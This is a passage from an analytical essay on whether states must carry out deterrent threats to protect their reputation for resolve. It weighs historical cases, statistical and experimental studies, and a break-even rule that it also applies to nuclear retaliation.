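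Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that John Orme read the Soviet evidence differently in a book published two years earlier. He argued that in several cases Soviet leaders did infer a lack of American resolve from weak responses to past conflicts.

The two findings may be compatible. A Soviet official could sensibly have thought that the United States would not fight for Angola but would fight for West Germany. Hopf's result is evidence against reputations carrying over from minor interests to vital ones, but a retreat in one distant civil war might still encourage an opponent in the next. A defender using the break-even rule should therefore count fewer later opponents. A government that punishes a neighbour's missile test might influence other states considering missile tests, but it should not count every state that might one day attack its capital.

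### Mercer's asymmetry

Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological reason why retreats might do little damage. His argument in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) relies on a distinction between situational explanations of behaviour, which point to circumstances such as an army that was not ready, and dispositional explanations, which point to lasting character. Only a dispositional explanation gives an observer much reason to expect the same behaviour in different circumstances.

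Mercer argued that leaders tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. On this view, they see an adversary that stands firm as resolute, but assume that one that backs down had little choice. Because they want allies to stand firm, they attribute an ally's firmness to its circumstances and its retreat to a lack of resolve.

| Observer | If the defender carries out its threat | If the defender holds back |
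|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Credits the defender's character | Credits the circumstances |
| Ally | Credits the circumstances | Blames the defender's character |

Critics of reputation often cite Mercer alongside Press, but Mercer's theory gives a defender more reason to carry out a threat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that, under this theory, a state can gain a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but cannot easily gain one for lacking resolve. Most other critics don't expect a state to gain either reputation.

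The asymmetry changes where the benefit of punishing comes from. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak defender punishes to avoid the damage that restraint would do to its reputation. If Mercer is right, adversaries excuse restraint, and the defender can gain only by raising their existing opinion of it. Suppose each later opponent would attack with probability 0.4 if the present crisis had never happened. Under a symmetrical theory, restraint might raise this to 0.5 and punishment might lower it to 0.3, which gives the gap of 0.2 used in the earlier worked example. Under Mercer's theory, punishment still lowers it to 0.3 but restraint leaves it at 0.4, so the gap is 0.1 and the benefit halves. With fifteen later opponents, the benefit falls from 11.4 to 5.7. Even with an endless series of opponents it would be only 7.2, less than the 10 that the defender loses by punishing.

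The gain should also be largest the first time. An adversary that already considers the defender resolute will learn little from another punishment, and it will attribute an occasional lapse to circumstances. Mercer's theory therefore suggests that a defender with a long record of carrying out threats can leave one unfulfilled without much effect on how adversaries see it. Its allies may judge the lapse more harshly. When a hostile army seizes part of an ally's territory, the opinion of that ally and others like it may matter most.

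Mercer did not think that fighting reliably improves a state's reputation. In a passage that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote, he warned that "victory in war does not guarantee a reputation for resolve", especially among observers with strong motives to see the state as irresolute. Hitler's remark about Munich is also awkward for the theory, because he attributed a welcome concession to the contemptible character of the people who made it.

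A retreat can do harm even when an adversary attributes it to the situation, because the situation may recur. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo take this objection from Gregory Miller's work on alliances and note that Mercer's case studies cannot rule it out. An adversary that thinks a government backed down because its voters would not tolerate casualties has explained the retreat by circumstances, but it also has good reason to expect another retreat while those voters remain.

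### Leaders who worry about their own records

Press found that American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputation during the Berlin crises but paid no attention to the Soviet Union's. He returned to this in *Calculating Credibility*, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*. Leaders who ignored an enemy's record took care to keep their own commitments because they assumed the enemy was watching.

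Governments have prolonged wars and used force partly to protect their reputations. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memorandum that attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, and only 30% to the direct benefits of saving the south from communism. In 1975, soon after the defeat in Vietnam, the Ford administration responded aggressively when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, to show that the United States still had resolve. In the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that possible damage to the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan.

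In *Saving Face for the Sake of Deterrence* (1985), Patrick Morgan attributed leaders' preoccupation with credibility to the weakness of their threats. A government that promises nuclear retaliation on behalf of an ally knows that it would have little reason to carry out the threat, so it cannot be confident that anyone believes it. It tries to compensate by showing resolve in smaller disputes, where doing so is less dangerous. On this account, leaders would worry about credibility whether or not opponents considered their past behavior, because they doubt their own threats.

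Other explanations concern how leaders see the enemy and who advises them. The American Conservative suggests that leaders assume an opposing government is inherently more aggressive and irrational than their own, which would explain why they discount its retreats. Casler (2021) analysed the text of two collections of American national security documents and studied two early Cold War decisions. He found that concern for credibility makes diplomats and military officers more or less hawkish in their advice, depending on how their organisations have socialised them. A president may therefore hear more about reputation from one department than from another, even about the same opponent and dispute.

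Presidents also differ in how much they care about reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo contrast Jimmy Carter, who resisted his national security adviser's repeated calls to fight for reputation, with Bill Clinton, who often invoked reputation during crises. They attribute such differences to leaders' psychology and beliefs. But they also think the critics need to explain why so many experienced leaders believe in reputations if reputations have no effect, since the concern was clearly sincere in cases such as Vietnam and Afghanistan. The critics may have failed to find an effect that exists.

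Leaders' widespread belief that reputation matters is weak evidence on its own, since they can share a mistake. But it complicates current calculus theory. A leader who is convinced that his reputation is at stake has an additional reason to carry out his threat, and an opponent who knows this should find the threat more believable, even without looking at anyone's past. Because this effect comes from the leader's conviction, having actually punished an earlier offender may add nothing to it.

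### Past conduct inside estimates of interests

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that Press set up a false choice. In the game-theoretic models, a defender's past actions matter because opponents infer from them what it cares about and how much it minds fighting. Opponents' estimates of its interests therefore rest partly on its past actions, but Press counts such estimates as evidence for the rival theory.

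Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that an opponent values a disputed city highly. They believe an opponent that values it highly would back down one time in five, and one that doesn't would back down four times in five. The opponent backs down. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it values the city highly falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 27%. A year later, an official writes in a memorandum that the opponent has little interest in the city and will probably not fight for it. The official doesn't mention the earlier retreat, although the retreat produced the estimate. A researcher who sorts the memorandum by its stated reasons will file it under interests.

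Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote Press's acknowledgement that reputations would matter if leaders used an opponent's history of keeping commitments to assess its interests or power. But they object that his research concentrated on whether leaders cited past crises to justify their predictions, and paid much less attention to this indirect use of the past.

The objection weakens the evidence from officials' reasoning more than the evidence from trends. If the missed deadlines over Berlin had lowered Western estimates of how much the Soviet Union cared, Soviet credibility should have fallen even if nobody mentioned the deadlines, but it rose. A defender of reputation could reply that it would have risen further without the missed deadlines. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim. If broken threats slow the growth of credibility rather than ruin it, fewer wars would be worth fighting to prevent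 the damage.

### Why a crisis may be the wrong place to look

James Fearon pointed out that leaders know an opponent's record before a crisis starts, so they have already taken it into account. Once the crisis is under way, they concentrate on what is new, such as troop movements and the course of negotiations. A researcher who reads only the minutes of crisis meetings may therefore find no discussion of the opponent's past, even if it shaped everyone's starting assumptions.

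A defender's record can also affect which crises happen at all. Suppose ten states consider attacking a defender. Six decide against it because of the defender's history of punishing attackers, and four attack because the prize is exceptionally valuable to them. The archives of those four crises will be full of discussion about the prize, while the six states that reputation deterred will have left no crisis to study. A researcher who relies on these archives will examine immediate deterrence but miss general deterrence.

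Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that opponents may adjust their demands to the defender's reputation. A challenger will ask for more from a government it thinks is weak than from one it thinks is strong. The weak government may then resist about as often as the strong one, because the demands it faces are harder to accept, and counting who won each crisis would not show the difference between them.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina had sought the islands from Britain for decades. Its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had dealt with colonial disputes by negotiating rather than using force. He pointed to Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where in his view Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. The ruling junta concluded that Britain would not fight for the Falklands.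 Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that this reasoning came before the invasion. Between the landing and the arrival of the British task force, Argentine representatives often said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them, but a study of those weeks would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered.

The example clearly shows how leaders can turn a past record into a judgement about an opponent's interests and then stop mentioning the record. It is less clear how much the record contributed to the decision to invade. The junta also had domestic motives for a war, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo acknowledge, although they think it would probably not have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly. There were also signs at the time that Britain had little interest in the islands, including its plan to withdraw its Antarctic patrol ship, HMS *Endurance*. Current calculus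 theory can explain much of the junta's mistake from such evidence.

Costa Méndez's choice of precedents should also worry anyone who hopes to send a message by carrying out a threat. Britain did use force at Suez, invading Egypt alongside France and Israel, but it then withdrew under American pressure. A defender has limited control over whether observers remember the invasion or the withdrawal. Britain's view of the Falklands mattered as well. The junta had relied on the wrong precedents, because Argentina discovered after the invasion, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write, that the British did not regard the islands as a colony and would not negotiate over them as they had elsewhere.

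### Saddam Hussein and the American record

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that, before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Saddam Hussein had concluded from two decades of American conduct that Americans would not accept heavy casualties. He observed that the United States left Lebanon after the killing of its marines there in 1983. In 1991 it drove Iraq out of Kuwait but did not go on to Baghdad. It withdrew from Somalia in 1993 after losing soldiers and was reluctant to risk casualties in the Kosovo war of 1999. Saddam therefore doubted that it would fight through Iraqi cities to overthrow him. He thought Iran was more resolute, because he had seen how much it would endure in its long war with Iraq.

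In *Doubling Down on Reputation*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016), whose work they were criticising, agrees that Saddam considered how the United States had performed in past conflicts. But she argues that he believed the American threat, expected an attack and chose to resist anyway. By her count, the United States carried out every compellent threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007. If such a record were enough to make an opponent give in, Saddam should have given in. After the Cold War, those threats still failed more often than they succeeded.

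Pfundstein Chamberlain explains this by dividing resolve into willingness to begin military action, willingness to bear the burden of a continuing war, and willingness to inflict violence on the opponent. The United States was very willing to begin, because its power made limited attacks easy, but Saddam doubted that it would bear the burden or inflict the violence needed to remove him. She makes the same point about the 2011 air campaign in Libya. A president who orders air strikes and rules out ground troops shows that he will act, but not that he would accept a long and bloody war.

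The two sides disagree less about Saddam than their titles suggest, since both say that he used America's past to judge what it would do. He seems to have used it to estimate how much the United States would endure, and to have paid little attention to whether it had kept its word. This counts against the narrow form of past actions theory, which concerns whether the threatener kept its commitments, but supports the broader idea of a reputation for resolve. It also shows why the circumstances of a retreat matter, since an opponent can expect some of them, such as an aversion to casualties, to last.

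Carrying out a threat in a way that risks few losses may therefore fail to teach future opponents what the defender wants them to learn. If they already expect air strikes and think they can survive them, another round confirms what they believe. They would learn more from a punishment in which the defender accepted heavy losses, but those losses would raise c in the break-even rule and could also lead the defender to stop early. Saddam judged the United States by the wars it cut short, so a government that begins a punishment and abandons it when the losses mount may end up with a worse reputation than one that never began.

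### Russia's nuclear warnings over Ukraine

In 2016 the Russian foreign policy editor Fyodor Lukyanov rejected the idea that Barack Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had encouraged Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine the following year. Pfundstein Chamberlain quotes an interview in which he said the two crises "had nothing to do with one another". His view fits current calculus theory, though an editor's public comment is far weaker evidence than a record of what Putin told his advisers.

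The same question has since arisen about Russia's own threats. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and he soon put nuclear forces on higher alert. In September he said that Russia would use every means available to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. Russia then declared four partly occupied Ukrainian regions its own. In November Ukraine recaptured Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Western governments went on to supply tanks, longer-range missiles and fighter aircraft, and in 2024 the United States allowed Ukraine to fire American missiles into Russia.

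Western governments became bolder as each warning passed without nuclear use, which is what past actions theory predicts. But they would also have become bolder if each step had taught them that Russia did not consider that particular weapon or city worth a nuclear war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe this indirect route, in which past conduct changes an estimate of interests. Or governments may have thought the risk no smaller than before, but become more willing to run it because Ukraine's need and the West's stake in the outcome were growing.

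The timing of Western fear is more informative. In October 2022, after months of unfulfilled warnings, President Biden said publicly that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Russian forces were then losing ground quickly, and Russia had more at stake than in the spring. Past actions theory has trouble explaining why the warnings would seem more serious at that point, while current calculus theory explains it easily. The pattern resembles the Berlin crises, except that a change in the stakes, rather than Soviet missiles, made the threats seem more credible. The evidence has the same weakness as in the Berlin cases, because Biden may have been alarmed more by the consequences of nuclear use than by its likelihood.

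It is also uncertain how many of Russia's threats failed. Russia warned of unspecified consequences for interference without making clear whether interference meant supplying shells or sending an army. If Putin mainly wanted to keep NATO forces from openly fighting Russia, the threat had worked through the end of 2024, and the arms deliveries did not test it. The September warning about Russian territory was closer to a deterrent threat with a definite trigger, and the recapture of Kherson came closer to showing that such a threat had failed.

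Press was writing decades after the Soviet threats, so he could compare them with what American and British officials had said about them in private. Most of the equivalent discussions about Ukraine are still secret. Western conduct since 2022 is consistent with governments judging each Russian threat largely by what Russia had at stake, but we cannot tell from conduct alone how much of that judgement came from watching earlier threats go unfulfilled.

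## Checking the record against statistics and experiments

Archives document only the crises that took place, so if a defender's record works mainly by discouraging crises, as Fearon's argument suggests, researchers have to compare states that faced a new challenge with states that did not. Political scientists have done this with lists of disputes going back two centuries. Others have run experiments in which they invent a country's record and ask people to predict what it will do next.

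Early statistical studies gave mixed results. Paul Huth and several co-authors repeatedly found that a state that had been conciliatory in one crisis fared worse in later dealings with the same opponent. *Revisiting Reputation* points out that they studied either great powers protecting other states or long-standing rivals, so the same parties were often in dispute over the same issue. They also frequently found that bullying in one crisis led to trouble in the next, which fits poorly with the view that toughness deters. Fearon objected that they had grouped states that bargained well in an earlier crisis with states that had no earlier crisis, which biased the results towards finding an effect.

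Other researchers disagreed with Huth or complicated his findings. Joseph Grieco found that countries that had not used force in past crises faced more challenges from the same opponent, but countries that had been defeated faced fewer. Vesna Danilovic found that a great power's interests in a dispute were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it could protect another state. Mark Crescenzi found evidence that states acquire reputations for violence, which may alarm other states as well as deter them. Danilovic's result, often cited against reputation, only ranks two influences. Even if interests matter more than the record, a later attack could still be more likely if the defender holds back (q0) than if it punishes (q1).

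### Counting who gets challenged

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo designed their 2015 study to test reputation on its own. They used a list of 2,332 militarised disputes between countries from 1816 to 2001, including threats and shows of force, border violations and wars. Their data have a separate entry for each pairing of a possible challenger and a possible target in each year, so they could distinguish the disputes a government started from those started against it. A government that has just backed down may pick a fight to restore its image. If the researchers had counted every dispute it was involved in, they might have mistaken its aggression for a loss of respect among its opponents.

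They gave a country a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and achieved its full aims. They left out less clear outcomes. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 militarily, for example, but it showed great resolve by attacking a stronger opponent. Each reputation starts at 1 in the year after the dispute and falls by 0.1 a year, reaching zero after a decade.

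As a check, they also combined retreats and forceful victories into one score. They subtracted the victories from the retreats and divided the result by all the country's disputes in the past ten years, giving recent disputes more weight. A country whose only disputes were a retreat last year (weight 0.9) and a victory five years ago (weight 0.5) scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.29, on a scale from −1 for the best record to 1 for the worst.

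Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then controlled for other things that make disputes more or less likely: the two countries' military and economic capabilities, how democratic they were, whether they were neighbours or allies, and whether either was a major power. They also controlled for how many disputes the target had been in over the previous decade, because a country that is often in disputes has more chances both to back down and to be challenged.

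| Comparison | Chance of facing a new dispute |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how often the target is in disputes | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent it yielded to | About 1.6 times as high |
| Yielded over territory last year, new disputes over territory only | More than 15 times as high |
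| No military victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 1.5 times as high |

The harm from yielding remained when the analysis used a different list of crises, used the combined score, or compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. It was smaller than the effect of many measures of power, but slightly larger than the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair that includes a full autocracy.

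Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a benefit from fighting and winning only when they adjusted for how often the target had been in disputes. Without that adjustment, the benefit was close to zero. The adjustment was reasonable, because countries that win wars tend to be in many disputes, and this could hide a real benefit. But a defender who counts on a victory to deter later opponents is still relying on the weaker of the two results. Together, the results are also the reverse of Mercer's theory, in which adversaries give a country credit for standing firm and excuse it for backing down.

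The study can't show that the retreat caused the next challenge. A government might yield because its army is in disarray, and then attract another challenger for the same reason. A broad index of population, industry and military strength would probably miss this disarray, and comparing the same pair of countries at different times controls only for factors that never change. If temporary weakness explains part of the association, that part gives no reason to carry out a threat, because punishing the challenger wouldn't fix the army's disarray.

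In *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain made the more sweeping objection that the findings were invalid because the study didn't measure reputation. She has a point, since a reputation is a belief and the data cover only behaviour. But a defender deciding whether to punish mainly wants to know whether more attacks will follow if it holds back, and a reliable answer would be useful even if nobody knew what the attackers had been thinking.

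### Who learns from a retreat

The size of the audience, n in the break-even rule, depends on whether countries learn from disputes they took no part in. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the opponent that had won the concession, yielding still raised the chance of a challenge by about 60%, compared with more than 100% when that opponent was included. Other states therefore behaved as if they were paying attention, which supports counting them in n, but at a reduced weight.

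The subject of the dispute made a much bigger difference. Yielding over territory was followed by a sharp rise in territorial disputes, while yielding over something else had a far smaller effect on them that was not statistically significant. Disputes over who should govern a country followed a similar pattern, but disputes over policy did not, possibly because policy disputes vary so much.

The fifteenfold figure may not reflect a country's reputation beyond the neighbour it yielded to. A country with an unsettled border may yield one year and face a renewed claim the next because the neighbour still wants the rest of the land. For the ally in the earlier example, whose strip of territory a hostile army has seized, the result is a strong reason to expect more trouble from that army and a weaker reason to expect it from elsewhere.

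Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also checked whether a country's bad reputation lasts after the leader who backed down is replaced. They found no statistically detectable difference between countries that still had that leader and countries that had replaced him. A new government seems to inherit the reputation. If so, a leader who thinks only about the years left in office will undervalue a punishment that helps successors, and voters cannot repair the damage by removing the leader who backed down.

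### What people infer from an invented record

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden weakness because the researcher assigns the record at random. For *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth recruited 1,804 Americans online and had them read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, A and B. Some participants read that A had stood firm in its earlier disputes with B, and others read that it had backed down. The researchers also varied which country was stronger, whether A still had the same leader, and how much control that leader had over foreign policy.

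On average, participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had stood firm. A difference that large would change some would-be attackers' decisions. The attacker in the first table of payoffs, for instance, attacks only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 40%. The effect was about the same whether A was the stronger country, the weaker one or an equal, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that observers ignore the record. But all the earlier disputes were with the same opponent, so participants may have used them to judge how much A cared about its quarrel with B.

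The participants also had little other information. In a second experiment, Renshon and colleagues used a detailed scenario about the United States and Iran, adapted from a war game at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. A record of standing firm raised participants' estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment but still large, although the record took up only a small part of the text. The researchers cared more about whether an effect existed, and in which direction, than about its size. They thought some features of their design would exaggerate the effect and others, such as low stakes and inexpert participants, would understate it.

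Both the country and its leader acquired reputations. In the first experiment, the record changed estimates by about 35 percentage points even after a new leader took over. Keeping the same leader added 16 points if the leader had very little control over foreign policy and 24 if the leader had complete control. In the Iranian scenario, it added only 5 and 11 points. These results fit the historical data reasonably well, since an effect as small as the Iranian one would be hard to detect among real disputes. They also suggest that observers learn more about the leader and less about the country when a dictator carries out a punishment than when a cabinet does.

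In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo tested how much weight people give to past actions when they have other information. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary many features of a description at random and measure how much each one changes people's judgements. American participants relied heavily on capabilities and stakes, as Press would expect, but also on past actions and on signals sent during the crisis. People evidently use both past actions theory and current calculus theory when they can.

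A government's conduct at home can affect its reputation abroad. In 1981, President Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and his national security adviser called it "Reagan's first foreign policy decision". *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2023) tested the idea on 1,878 Americans. Each read five descriptions of possible leaders of an invented country and judged whether each would send the navy into a disputed sea if the United States imposed a blockade.

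| What the leader had done | Increase in the share of leaders judged likely to use force |
|---|---|
| Sent the military in an earlier crisis instead of giving up territory | 26 percentage points |
| Ordered police to crush protests, killing 2,000 people | 24 points |
| Took power in a coup | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on health reform | 7 points |

Goldfien and colleagues explain why repression at home can reveal nearly as much as fighting abroad. A leader in an international crisis may fight to look tough, so observers discount the fight. A leader who fears being overthrown by protesters is too concerned with survival to try to impress foreigners. The problem of fighting to look tough also arises in Kreps and Wilson's model, where weak defenders imitate strong ones. A defender that says it is punishing an attacker to protect its credibility therefore gives observers a reason to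 learn less from the punishment.

In a smaller follow-up experiment that used China instead of Arcadia, crushing protests had about two thirds of the effect of standing firm in an earlier crisis, so the nearly equal effects in the main experiment may not be typical. Even so, one more punishment abroad will change opponents' opinion of a leader less if they already know how that leader has treated strikers, protesters and rivals. The break-even rule should use that smaller change.

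These experiments are limited because they tested members of the public rather than governments. Goldfien and colleagues cite a comparison of 48 pairs of experiments on elites and ordinary people, in which 88% of the effects were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups. This suggests that elites and the public reason in similar ways. It is weaker evidence of how a cabinet would act on that reasoning, since no participant had to risk a war.

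### Backing down and failing to punish

Nearly all this evidence concerns states that backed down during a crisis, not states that declined to punish a forbidden act after it happened. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo recorded whether a country yielded, but not whether it had threatened to punish anyone. They would count a country as yielding if it gave up land in response to an ultimatum, even if it had never made a threat, but they might not count a government that suffered a raid and didn't retaliate, if it conceded nothing.

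Failing to retaliate after a raid could hurt a defender's reputation either less or more than yielding to a demand. Yielding gives the challenger something, so it shows others that they can profit by making demands, while holding back after a raid may show only that the defender saw no point in more fighting. But a defender that had promised to retaliate has also broken its word, unlike a government that yielded without having made a threat.

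Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) deals with broken threats of this kind. It starts from the puzzle that a state can easily claim intentions it doesn't have, so an opponent has no obvious reason to believe it. In Sartori's model, states meet repeatedly over issues that matter to them to different degrees. A reputation for honesty makes their statements believable, and a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and to get its way in the near future. A defender that doesn't carry out its threat is therefore also worse off in later disputes where it means what it says but isn't believed.

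This loss comes from failing to carry out a threat, not from restraint alone. Sartori's argument therefore gives a defender some reason to carry out a threat already made, but a stronger reason to avoid making empty threats in the first place.

Threats can also deter without any record behind them. Tingley and Walter, in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, let defenders in a laboratory game send opponents free messages, and the threats kept some opponents out in the early rounds. Defenders who had made a threat also became more eager to fight. Opponents who know this have a reason to believe a threat from someone they have never dealt with.

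Sanctions come closer to the choice a defender faces after a failed threat. When a target ignores a sanctions threat, the sender has to impose the sanctions or let the matter drop, and later targets can see which it did. In *Sending a Message* (2013), Timothy Peterson found that targets of American sanctions threats were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from a threat against somebody else, and more likely if it had recently punished a target that resisted. This is some of the most relevant evidence for the government whose neighbour has tested a missile. The main difference is that many sanctions threats demand that the target change something it is already doing, whereas the neighbour was told not to start.

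A government that faces several separatist groups is in nearly the same position as Selten's chain store, because each group can watch how the government treats the others before deciding whether to make its own demand. Barbara Walter found in *Building Reputation* (2006) that governments are less willing to compromise with one group when more groups might come forward later. This is in line with the theory, but the students in her later experiment with Tingley gave way more often when they had more opponents.

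A government's refusal to compromise shows that it believes in reputation, but not that other groups learn from the refusal. Goldfien and colleagues report that Walter and a 2018 study by Bormann and Savun both found that reputations do form between governments and separatists. Separatist disputes favour this, because the groups live under the same government, want similar things and can easily see what happened to the last group that made demands. A state with scattered disputes over trade, borders and weapons should expect weaker reputational effects.

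### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, President Obama said that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line for the United States. A year later, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the suburbs of Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them, but called them off when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. This is one of the clearest recent examples of a deterrent threat that failed and was not carried out.

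Critics said that Obama had damaged American credibility everywhere, and some blamed him for Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following year. In War on the Rocks, Pfundstein Chamberlain calls the reasoning behind this criticism the "take-action reputation" theory, in which a state must follow through on every commitment today if its threats are to work tomorrow. She set out to test only this theory, not the broader claim that states learn from one another's past behaviour. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results support the broader claim, but they don't show that the failure to carry out an air strike in Syria would affect Russian plans for Ukraine, which was a different kind of dispute with a different opponent.

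*Fighting for Credibility*, an article on American conflicts with weaker opponents since the 1991 Gulf War, argues that reputation did play a part in Syria because the crisis of 2012 and 2013 followed patterns from earlier confrontations. Syria agreed to hand over its declared chemical weapons while American strikes still looked possible, plausibly because it feared them. If so, the threat that had failed to deter the attack still helped the United States get a concession in return for not striking, and observers could have seen the outcome as a bargain rather than a retreat.

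Syria's later actions support neither side very well. Its forces used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 they used sarin again. President Trump responded by hitting the air base involved with 59 cruise missiles. A year later Syrian forces carried out another chemical attack, at Douma, and the United States, Britain and France launched a larger round of strikes. Obama's restraint in 2013 and Trump's strike in 2017 are hard to compare, because in between Russian forces had entered the war and Syria had given up most of its sarin. But anyone who blames the later attacks on Obama's restraint also has to explain why Trump's strike did not prevent the attack at Douma.

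The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 raised similar fears about allies. In an interview for the Cato Institute's *Credibility*, the political scientist Joshua Byun used survey data on allied opinion to argue that a country can be credible without a general reputation for resolve. His argument fits the idea that resolve depends on the situation. An ally can think that the United States was right to leave Afghanistan and still expect it to defend South Korea. But the withdrawal ended a long war, so opinion about it is weak evidence of how allies would react if the United States did nothing after an attack on one of them.

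### Where the disagreement has narrowed

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed a group of new books and saw a step towards consensus that reputation matters. Scholars had begun to ask when, rather than whether, observers draw conclusions from past behaviour. Yarhi-Milo had taken a side in the debate she was reviewing, but the change is visible elsewhere. Press limited his claim to crises, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that policymakers sometimes overrate reputation. Casler has written separately that the evidence supports neither the "doomsayers" nor those who think there is "nothing to see here".

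Jervis and his co-authors also found large gaps in the research. Researchers had concentrated on the situation and paid too little attention to the psychology of the people judging it, and they had studied reputation for resolve so heavily that they neglected other kinds. The second gap matters a good deal for failed threats, because failing to carry out a threat directly damages a reputation for honesty, which the best statistics don't measure.

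### Putting the estimates into the break-even rule

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report how many times more likely a challenge becomes, but the break-even rule uses the difference between two probabilities. Doubling a 1% chance adds one percentage point, while doubling a 30% chance adds thirty. The defender therefore also has to estimate how often it would face challenges if the present crisis had never happened.

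Their list averages about 12.5 disputes a year worldwide. If these were spread evenly over a hundred states, each would be a target about once every eight years. Some states have far more enemies than others, so the calculation below also covers defenders who expect a challenge every four years or every two.

The low estimate assumes that holding back makes challenges 1.6 times as frequent as normal, as it did among states outside the original dispute, and that punishing has no benefit of its own. The difference in the first year between the rate of challenges after holding back and the rate after punishing is then 0.6 times the normal rate. The high estimate assumes that holding back doubles the normal rate and that successful punishment reduces it by a third, which matches the result for military victory. The difference is then about 1.33 times the normal rate.

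In both cases, suppose the gap shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year and disappears after ten years, as in the study's measure. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, now applied to years instead of opponents, the discounted gaps over the ten years add up to about 3.7 times the first-year gap. If the defender loses 8 from each later challenge, as before, the benefit of punishing is the normal rate × the first-year gap × 8 × 3.7.

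| Normal rate of challenges | Benefit, low estimate | Benefit, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One every eight years | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| One every four years | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| One every two years | 8.9 | 19.9 |

Carrying out a threat at a loss of 10 is worthwhile in only one of these six cases, when the defender has many challengers and the high estimate is right. To break even, the defender must normally expect a little more than one challenge every four years on the high estimate, or more than one every two years on the low estimate. The earlier worked example, with 50% and 30% chances of attack, used a ratio of about 1.7, which is within the range of the evidence. Punishment looked attractive there mainly because every opponent was so likely to attack in the first place.

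Several of these assumptions favour punishment. Most disputes on the list are much smaller than wars, so the defender's loss from a typical one may be far less than 8. If the loss is 2 per dispute, the largest benefit in the table falls to about 5. The high estimate also applies only when the defender uses force and wins, and an embargo or a single night of air strikes doesn't meet that condition. If half of the association comes from hidden weakness, every figure halves again.

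The answer could reverse in disputes over territory. Suppose a defender normally expects a territorial challenge once in forty years, but yielding makes a challenge fifteen times as likely. The benefit of punishing is then about 10.4, just enough to justify it. If only a third of that increase comes from reputation, and the rest from a neighbour who wanted more land all along, the benefit is about 3.5. A government deciding whether to fight for an ally's lost strip of territory would need to know how much of the increase comes from reputation, and the statistics do not separate the two causes.

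## Applying the reputation test to a nuclear attack

The estimates so far come from disputes that both sides survived. A nuclear attack may leave the defender with no later disputes, or it may destroy a single air base and leave the whole world watching how the defender responds. The break-even rule must be applied to these two cases separately.

### A destroyed state has no later opponents

In final retaliation n is zero, so the benefit to the defender's own reputation is zero, as it is for a weak defender facing its last opponent in Kreps and Wilson's model. But the defender's own loss, c, is also close to zero, which makes the rule misleading, because even the slightest benefit would then favour retaliation. If a submarine commander saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that some successor state would one day benefit from a fearsome reputation, the rule would favour killing tens of millions of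 people for that chance.

The rule goes wrong here because it counts only the defender's losses, while nearly all the harm falls on other people. Anyone who proposes a purpose for final retaliation has to weigh that purpose against the deaths it would cause.

Lewis's point that a commander may not know whether his country still exists does little to support the argument from reputation. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it does. If it does, a reputation for retaliating would be worth 10 to it, but retaliation would also carry a 10% chance of provoking another strike, with a loss of 500, for an expected loss of 50. The country can benefit from its reputation or suffer another strike only if it has survived, so the one-in-five chance reduces both figures by the same proportion, and the expected loss is still five times the benefit.

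### Setting an example for other nuclear states

Retaliation might still deter others. James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, considered this in a 1987 article that Foreign Policy In Focus' *Massive Retaliation by the Loser of a Nuclear War* quotes at length. He accepted that the usual reason for carrying out a threat is to deter similar conduct later. But he thought that after a massive Soviet attack, a comparable situation of deterrence was unlikely to arise again even in the fairly distant future, and that the hope of stabilising one was "much too uncertain an end to justify the destruction".

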